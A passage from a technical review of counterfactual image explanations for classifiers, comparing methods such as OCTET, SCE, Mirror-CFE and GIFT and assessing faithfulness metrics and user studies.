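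Matching labels are also a weak guarantee that the reconstruction hasn't changed the classifier's score. Suppose the probability of "forward" is 0.30 for the query, 0.48 for the reconstruction and 0.60 for the counterfactual. The reconstruction keeps the query's label, yet it accounts for 0.18 of the total rise of 0.30. Reporting all three scores would reveal this.

In OCTET, the loss term that matches the classifier's features is meant to prevent the problem during inversion. This term preserved many more labels but, surprisingly, hardly affected the images' measured quality. It may have restored small details that affect the classifier's output, such as a distant brake light, without affecting averages over the whole picture. But the optimisation could also satisfy the term by adding a faint pattern that produces the right features without restoring the missing object. The result would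 be an adversarial example that preserves a label instead of changing it. One could check for this by testing whether the reconstructions also keep their labels under a second driving classifier.

Region-constrained methods mostly avoid this problem, because they keep the original pixels outside the edited area.

### Natural edits that exploit a quirk

An edit can look natural, start from an accurate reconstruction and still misrepresent the classifier. For example, if we darken someone's blond hair in ten equal steps, the probability of "blond" might fall from 0.95 to 0.05 overall but dip to 0.45 at the second step before rising back to 0.80. A search for the smallest change that flips the label would stop at that dip. The user would see slightly darker hair and conclude that the classifier stops calling hair blond at this shade, although the label doesn't change for good until several steps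 later.

Bender and colleagues argue that such dips also occur among realistic images, so restricting the search to realistic images does not rule them out. Their fidelity criterion therefore requires that the change be plausible in practice and that the classifier respond to it strongly enough to cross the decision boundary robustly. They say that DiVE, ACE, DiME and FastDiME address only the first requirement.

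To measure robustness, they train a second network to reproduce the original classifier's outputs, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip this copy:

$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{\text{edits that flip both networks}}{\text{edits that flip the original classifier}}$$

If 90 edits change the classifier's prediction and 60 of them also change the copy's prediction, the rate is 0.67. Edits that exploit quirks in one network's weights should usually fail on the other.

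The table gives this rate as a percentage, with the flip rate on the original classifier in brackets. In the "tagged" tests, a copyright tag in the corner of the training photographs correlated with smiling. The tissue samples had a similar flaw, since all the malignant ones came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
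| Smile | 98.0 (99.0) | 91.0 (100.0) | 78.0 (100.0) | 92.6 (81.0) |
| Blond hair | 80.4 (51.0) | 64.1 (92.0) | 52.3 (75.0) | 97.8 (91.0) |
| Smile, tagged | 55.9 (34.0) | 12.4 (88.5) | 14.8 (57.5) | 100.0 (94.0) |
| Smile, tagged, vision transformer | 54.6 (59.0) | 15.6 (90.0) | 10.7 (75.0) | 63.9 (66.5) |
| Square | 100.0 (3.4) | 28.4 (31.9) | 36.7 (24.0) | 96.1 (100.0) |
| Tissue samples | 29.2 (56.5) | 44.6 (93.0) | 60.0 (77.5) | 100.0 (53.0) |

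On ordinary smiles, most flips from every method also work on the copy. The methods differ on the harder tasks. With tagged portraits, DiME flipped 88.5% of decisions, but only about one in eight of those flips worked on the copy. Good results on smiles, the most common benchmark, are therefore poor evidence that a method will be faithful on other tasks.

The two numbers need to be read together. ACE has a perfect non-adversarial rate on Square because every edit that flipped the classifier also flipped the copy, but only 3.4% of its attempts flipped the classifier. Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of all attempts that flipped both networks. On the tissue samples, this share is 53% for SCE, 47% for FastDiME and 41% for DiME, so SCE's advantage is much smaller than it is on the non-adversarial rate alone.

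SCE trains a copy of the classifier on blended images, softened labels and adversarial examples, which should smooth out local dips in the copy's response. The search follows the copy's gradient but stops only when the original classifier's prediction flips. On the Square dataset, removing the smoothing reduced SCE's flip rate from 100% to 2%. Keeping the smoothing but removing the diffusion model, which keeps the edits realistic, reduced the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%. SCE needs both parts, at least on this very simple dataset.

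However, the measure probably favours SCE, the only one of the four methods that uses a copy of the classifier. SCE searches with one copy, and the test uses another. An edit that works on the first is likely to work on the second, even if both copies have lost some detail of the original.

### When a flip does not carry over

An edit can also fail to transfer because it exposes a real peculiarity of the classifier. In STEEX, for example, red gleams on buildings made the driving classifier output "stop". Such gleams may be rare in the training images, so a copy trained to match the classifier on ordinary streets might never learn to respond to them. The edit would then count as adversarial, but an engineer auditing a car that uses the original classifier would still need to know that it reacts to the gleams.

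The non-adversarial rate can also count edits that are meaningless to people as successes, because adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. The rate measures whether two networks agree about an edit. This helps filter out edits that work only because of quirks in one network's weights, but an edit on which the networks disagree isn't necessarily unfaithful.

Testing the edit on more images would help distinguish the two cases. If adding red gleams to a hundred other streets often makes the original classifier output "stop", the effect is systematic, even if the same edit doesn't change the copy's output. If the output changes on only one street, and changes back when the gleam moves slightly, the effect is probably a quirk with little practical importance. This test uses only the classifier under study, but it requires an edit that a person can recognise and repeat.

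### Putting faithfulness first

Some researchers think that realism should have lower priority. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) expresses this in a section heading, "Faithful first, Plausible second". It defines a counterfactual $x'$ as faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for the target class:

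$$x'\sim \mathcal{X}_\theta\mid y^+$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $y^+$ for the target class. An ordinary definition of plausibility would compare $x'$ with real members of that class instead.

Sampling can approximate the learned distribution. The sampler repeatedly changes an input in the direction that the classifier associates with the target class, adding random noise at each step. Many runs produce a collection of inputs that shows what the classifier has learned about the class, and one can then compare an explanation with this collection. Under this definition, a faithful counterfactual is not guaranteed to look realistic, and it should look wrong if the classifier has learned the class poorly.

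*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mirror-CFE, which starts from the classifier's own features, whereas most methods search the codes of a separate generator. The last layer of many classifiers draws a flat boundary between two classes in this feature space. Mirror-CFE treats that boundary as a mirror and moves the query image's features straight through it towards their reflection.

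Let $z_s$ be the features of the query image, and let $w$ and $b$ be the differences between the two classes' weights and biases in the last layer. The point at step $k$ on this path is

$$z_k=z_s-2k\,\frac{w^\top z_s+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

This is the query at $k=0$, a point on the boundary at $k=0.5$, and the reflection at $k=1$. If the target class starts with a probability of 0.10 in a two-class comparison, its probability is 0.50 on the boundary, 0.75 at $k=0.75$ and 0.90 at the reflection. The path therefore depends only on the classifier, and the user can choose a confidence level in advance.

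Mirror-CFE trains a decoder to turn the features back into an image, with a discriminator to encourage realism. One of its losses compares the classifier's features for the decoded image with the intended $z_k$. But the decoder can still produce the intended features through changes that a viewer can't see. When Chowdhury and colleagues used an ordinary penalty on distance from the query image, the decoder learned to add imperceptible noise. They replaced the penalty with one that makes distances between images roughly follow distances between features.

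Using the classifier as the encoder also loses detail, because a classifier isn't trained to keep information that doesn't help predict the label. Higher-resolution decoded images came out blurred or artificial. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore pass details from the classifier's earlier layers directly to the decoder, and use a class activation map to choose where the image may change. The final image depends on these additions as well as on the path through feature space.

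Mirror-CFE still produced some adversarial images. Chowdhury and colleagues judged the first image after the classifier's prediction flipped to be adversarial in their blood-cell example and in two of their three clothing examples. Continuing to the reflection produced more recognisable changes but moved the image further from the query.

Another test for adversarial edits is to blur each counterfactual and classify it again. On handwritten digits, 99% of Mirror-CFE's images still had the target label after blurring, compared with 79% for C3LT and 61% for ExpGAN, two generator-based methods. This test needs no second classifier, but it can miss adversarial edits. On blood cells, 99% of the images made with PGD, a standard adversarial attack, also kept the target label. The test would also wrongly fail counterfactuals for a classifier that really depends on fine wrinkles, because blurring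 removes them.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested only ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and most of their quantitative comparison uses 28-by-28-pixel images of digits and clothing. They give no results for street scenes. A scene with several moving objects would be much harder for the decoder to handle.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues avoid training any network besides the classifier. They want to know what would make a classifier change its output from healthy to diseased, and take the material for the edit from images that it already classifies as diseased:

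1. For each of these reference images, a tool called ReX masks different parts and runs the classifier again. It finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep the diseased label.
2. The method finds the reference image closest to the query and collects the pixel values from its minimal set.
3. It places a small rectangle on the query, by default where the abnormality lies in the reference image. A clinician can choose another place.
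4. It moves the pixels inside the rectangle gradually towards the collected values and runs the classifier after each change.
5. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. If it does, an optional smoothing step softens the edges.

The procedure always gives the same result for the same image, and the user can trace every value in the edit to a reference image. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

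Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative. They used two versions of ReX's explanations. In the better version, the chosen pixels are enough to keep the diseased label, and removing them changes it. This version flipped the labels of 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin images within 0.48. Methods based on a GAN or a diffusion model flipped more of the skin images when allowed larger distances, but often changed the image substantially, sometimes into what looked like a different sample.

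This shows that small changes that flip a medical classifier can be found without a generator, but not that those changes are informative. The tests reward flipping the label and staying close to the original image, and an adversarial example would do very well at both. Kelly and colleagues accept that a small change unrelated to disease may flip the label, and say their method is meant to expose this. They leave testing whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

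Avoiding a generator also limits the possible edits. The method sorts the collected pixel values and discards duplicates, so it keeps a tumour's brightness but loses its shape and texture. A classifier that responds to irregular edges might change its prediction only if the rectangle happens to create one. The result also depends on the reference images, which may not include unusual forms of disease. The method replaces the generator's bias with a bias towards rectangles and the contents of the nearest reference image. This bias is easier to inspect, which is an advantage for auditing.

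### Why researchers still want realistic edits

The usual argument for generators is that users can learn little about how a classifier will behave on real images from its response to an impossible one. Jacob and colleagues make this point about STEEX without its distance penalty, where the images move so far from natural ones that they no longer resemble the classifier's training data. They say the explanation then loses much of its interest, but that the images still offer some insight because they exaggerate the features that matter to the classifier.

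Bender and colleagues also use a generator, but they value a poor-quality image that correctly reveals the relevant features over a beautiful one that does not. Their Square experiment gives a stronger reason than appearance to keep the generator. Without the diffusion model, fewer than half of SCE's flips carried over to the copy, so realistic edits seem to help the search avoid accidents of the classifier's weights.

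How much this matters depends on which images the classifier will receive in use. A driving classifier is unlikely to receive an image of a street with a rectangle of slightly shifted pixels, so its response to one is a poor guide to its behaviour on the road. A medical classifier, however, may well receive scans with artefacts from the equipment. If it outputs "tumour" for a bright patch that looks nothing like a tumour, the hospital needs to know, but a generator trained on clean scans might never produce that patch.

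## Do these explanations help people understand a classifier?

Even a faithful counterfactual can fail as an explanation, because the viewer may overlook the change that matters or infer the wrong rule from it. Researchers often test for this by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

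People can often predict a good classifier's outputs without understanding how it works. If a driving classifier is right about 90% of scenes, anyone who can judge the scenes correctly will predict 90% of its outputs. A useful test therefore needs plenty of scenes that the classifier gets wrong.

Automated scores cannot replace testing explanations with people. FID, LPIPS and the flip rate measure the images and the classifier's response to them, not what a viewer notices. Some automated tests come closer by planting a bias in a classifier and using a second network to check whether the bias shows up in the counterfactuals, as Singla's and Rodríguez's groups did with smiles and gender. Zemni and colleagues object that this still leaves out the user, who may not notice the bias even when it is visible. Users' ratings are not a safe substitute either. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, users rated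 one kind of explanation among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions of the model's behavior.

### The OCTET user study

Zemni and colleagues tested OCTET on people, using a classifier that predicts whether a car can turn right. They deliberately trained the classifier with a flaw, so that cars on the left of the road could also affect its output. The researchers therefore knew a fact about the classifier that participants could discover, which is usually missing in such studies.

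The 40 participants were volunteers familiar with deep learning, who Zemni and colleagues split at random into two groups of 20. Each person filled in an online form with two parts:

1. In the observation phase, both groups saw 16 street scenes with the classifier's decisions. One group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for each scene.
2. In the questionnaire phase, both groups saw 12 new scenes and guessed the classifier's output. Nobody saw counterfactuals in this phase.

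Each set of scenes contained equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. The classifier was wrong on half of the scenes, so someone who always judged the road correctly would have predicted only 50% of its outputs, as would someone who always answered "can turn right". Zemni and colleagues made five versions of the form with different random selections of images to reduce the influence of any one selection.

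| Group | People | Outputs predicted correctly | Mentioned the left side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With counterfactuals | 20 | 70% | 65% |
| Control | 20 | 52.5% | 0% |

People who had seen counterfactuals correctly predicted an average of 8.4 of the 12 outputs, compared with 6.3 for the control group (p = 0.0028).

The last column comes from written answers. After the 12 predictions, participants explained their guess for one more scene, then said whether they had noticed any particular behaviour or any problem in the classifier. Zemni and colleagues found that 13 people in the counterfactual group used the word "left", and nobody in the control group did.

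### How much the study shows

The study is good evidence that people can learn something about a classifier from OCTET's images that they would not learn from the classifier's decisions alone. Even with 20 people per group, the gap in the written answers is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The exact rate is much less certain, since a standard 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 20 runs from about 43% to 82%.

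The reason the counterfactuals helped is less clear. Participants could work out each counterfactual's label, since it must be the opposite of the original's, so the counterfactual group saw 32 labelled street scenes and the control group saw only 16. Some of the benefit may have come from the additional examples, or from seeing two similar scenes with different labels, which a pair of real photographs might also provide. A control group with 16 extra photographs, or with saliency maps, would have been a stronger comparison.

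The planted flaw also suited OCTET, which can move cars and add them to a lane. STEEX can do neither, so it would probably have done worse. The result might have been different for a classifier that depended on the colour of traffic lights. The study tested only one classifier with one flaw, so it can't show how often counterfactuals would reveal faults. It also doesn't show how well people without a background in deep learning would do.

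Counting the word "left" is objective but crude. One person in the control group wrote that the classifier would not turn right when the lane was free but there was a dense row of parked cars, which may describe part of the flaw without using the word. An answer could also mention the left for some other reason. Asking about problems may have made participants more suspicious than someone who only glances at an explanation, although an engineer auditing a classifier would presumably be looking for problems anyway.

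Seven of the 20 people who saw the counterfactuals did not mention the left side, even though they had technical backgrounds and saw 16 examples. Zemni and colleagues take this as confirmation that people can miss a bias even when the images show it. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for any method that gives users image pairs and leaves them to interpret the pairs themselves.

### Other studies with people

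An earlier study, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), tested whether counterfactuals help people learn to tell bird species apart. Each explanation identifies a region in each of two photographs such that swapping one region into the other photograph pushes a classifier towards a different label. People who saw these explanations along with training examples did better than those who saw only the examples. This suggests that counterfactuals can direct attention to useful details, but the study didn't test whether they help people understand a classifier and its mistakes, as Zemni's did.

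Results for other kinds of explanation are mixed. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which collected over 2,100 responses, LIME helped people predict the outputs of a classifier of tabular data in both forward and counterfactual simulation. For text, none of the five methods tested clearly helped in forward simulation, according to a summary in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021). As in the OCTET study, people had seen 16 examples with explanations beforehand. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* also describes a study in which heat maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures.

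Bender and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on DiDAE, cite user studies in which saliency maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did. Automatic scores for the maps barely predicted how useful people found them. These results and OCTET's 70% do not establish that counterfactuals are better than saliency maps, because the models and tasks differ and OCTET's control group did not see the nearest training examples.

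In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested whether users benefit from controlling the search. In their laboratory study, 64 non-experts examined counterfactuals for a two-class classifier. One group used fixed settings, a second had settings that varied at random, and a third could choose how heavily to weight each feature and which features to exclude from the search. Excluding a feature is similar to freezing a category's style code in STEEX, although these participants worked with named features rather than regions of a photograph.

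Participants in all three groups could generate new counterfactuals as often as they liked, and Kölmel and colleagues took care to give the groups equivalent information. They point out that in many earlier studies the interactive version also gave participants more information about the model, so any benefit might have come from that information. The same concern applies to OCTET's comparison with its control group.

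The three groups did not differ in measured understanding or in satisfaction. People with fixed settings reported the highest understanding, and those who controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration. With only about 21 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that letting users choose regions will help them understand a classifier. Zemni and colleagues did not test this either, because their participants saw finished counterfactuals and could not target particular cars or the road.

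### From image pairs to a general rule

To predict a classifier's output on new images, a person has to infer a rule from separate examples. This is difficult because each pair of original and edited images fits several rules. If a red metal ball turns brown and the label changes, the classifier may be detecting red objects, red metal objects or brown objects. More pairs can narrow down the possibilities, but the person has to compare them.

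*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) automates this comparison and then tests the resulting rules. Zablocki also worked on STEEX and OCTET. The figures below come from the first version of *GIFT*; a revised version appeared in 2026.

GIFT has five stages:

1. An existing method such as OCTET or ACE makes counterfactuals for many images.
2. A vision-language model describes in words how each counterfactual differs from its original.
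3. A language model receives all the descriptions, along with the direction of each flip, and proposes rules that might explain them. It knows the classes only as 0 and 1.
4. Two tests check the proposed rules against the classifier.
5. The user, or an automatic procedure, combines promising rules and tests them again.

The fourth stage is essential, because the descriptions often contain errors and the language model may invent a pattern. The first test measures correlation. A model that answers questions about images checks whether a concept $c$, such as dense traffic, is present in each image. GIFT then computes the directed information between the concept and the classifier's output $y$:

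$$\mathrm{DI}(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}$$

Here $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and $I(c;y)$ is how much knowing the output reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if the concept and the output are unrelated, and 1 if the output is enough to tell whether an image contains the concept.

Rules that pass go on to a second test, in which an image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. With $M(x)$ as the classifier's output, 0 or 1, the effect on one image is

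$$e(x)=\begin{cases}M(x^{+c})-M(x) & \text{if } c \text{ is absent}\\ M(x)-M(x^{-c}) & \text{if } c \text{ is present}\end{cases}$$

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average of these values over all the images, ignoring the average's sign. Suppose 60 of 100 street scenes have no traffic in the left lane. Adding traffic changes the classifier's output from "can turn right" to "cannot" in 30 of them, and removing traffic from the other 40 changes it from "cannot" to "can" in 15. If no other outputs change, the CaCE is 45%. Flips in the opposite direction would cancel out some of these.

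This is close to the test on a hundred other streets suggested earlier for the red gleams on buildings.

### What GIFT found

Zablocki and colleagues first used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. They trained 12 classifiers on hidden rules such as "contains a yellow rubber object". The correct rule ranked first for 11 of them. For the twelfth, which detected red metal objects, GIFT produced "red object" and "metal object" separately, with CaCEs of 43% and 12%. Combining them gave the true rule, with a CaCE of 62%.

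GIFT found only 4 of the 12 rules when the vision-language model described each image separately instead of describing the changes between paired images. The captioning model for CLEVR could not describe changes of shape or size, so Zablocki and colleagues left out rules that depended on them, which made the test more favourable to GIFT.

If every edit worked perfectly, the true rule for a CLEVR classifier should have a CaCE of about 100%, because adding or removing the relevant object would always change the output. The true rules scored between 24% and 72%, so the editing and detection models evidently fail often. CaCE is therefore better for ranking rules than for estimating how strongly a concept affects the classifier.

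For a classifier of old and young faces, adding or removing glasses changed about 10% of decisions, more than any other single attribute tested. Grey hair changed only 4.5%. Glasses combined with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes had a causal concept effect (CaCE) of 26.8%. Zablocki and colleagues suspect that the effect of glasses reflects a correlation in the training data.

They then applied GIFT to the flawed classifier from the OCTET study. The classifier was flawed because every training image with vehicles on the left had been labeled "cannot turn right". GIFT proposed 13 concepts from about 150 image pairs, then edited images to test the three concepts with the highest directed information.

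| Concept | Directed information | CaCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% |

GIFT therefore described the planted flaw in words but did not rank it first. The three concepts also overlap, since adding dense traffic to a street usually adds some cars on the left. None of the 13 concepts referred specifically to the right lane. An engineer would want to compare the effects of cars in the left and right lanes, because cars on the right are a good reason not to turn right and cars on the left usually are not.

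Zablocki and colleagues argue that GIFT is useful partly because 35% of the people who saw counterfactuals in the OCTET study still missed the classifier's flaw. But the comparison is uneven, because GIFT needed about 20 pairs to find the flaw reliably and each participant saw only 16. *GIFT* also reports no user study, so it is uncertain whether its written rules would help people predict the classifier better than the images did. A sentence about traffic in the left lane is harder to overlook than a car in the corner of an image, but it can also make a tentative finding seem settled.

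GIFT can only describe changes that the counterfactual method makes. If it started from STEEX's images, it would have no evidence about the positions of cars. Zablocki and colleagues suggest combining several methods to address this limitation.

Other methods look for general patterns before anyone describes them in words. SCE, which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2025, groups similar changes from across a dataset and ranks the groups. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes single directions in a generator's code, each of which can produce counterfactuals for a whole dataset. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises text prompts to generate images that strongly activate a class, then uses a language model to explain what the classifier responds to. This needs no photographs, but it lacks the direct comparison between two similar images that was so useful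 in the CLEVR test.

### Confirmation bias when the user picks the region

Letting users choose which regions to change can make a counterfactual easier to read, but it also lets them test only the regions they already suspect. Someone who suspects that the traffic lights influence the decision will target them, and the decision will probably flip. RCSB's results with random regions suggest that such a flip is weak support for the suspicion unless changing other regions flips the decision less often.

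The flawed "turn right" classifier shows how easily people can miss a fault they don't expect. Zablocki and colleagues asked a language model what biases such a classifier might have, without giving it any counterfactuals. It listed the time of day, the weather, traffic lights and other sensible possibilities, but not cars on the left. People in OCTET's control group mostly mentioned cars on the right and road markings. A user who chose regions from either list would probably have found edits that flipped the decision without ever testing the left lane.

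Unrestricted searches are a useful safeguard because the classifier's gradient, not the user, determines where the image changes. But they also miss some features, such as the gleams on buildings. It therefore makes sense to run unrestricted searches on many images first, then target both the regions they identify and some that nobody suspects.

Users can also make the targeted tests fairer by deciding in advance which regions to compare and what result would count against their suspicion. They should use the same range of values for $\lambda$ and the same number of images for each region, and report failures as well as flips. If editing the traffic lights flips 18 of 20 decisions and editing the buildings flips 17, the result gives no reason to single out the lights as the explanation. If editing the buildings flips only 2, the result supports the suspicion that the lights matter, and the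 user should repeat the comparison on images other than those that prompted it.
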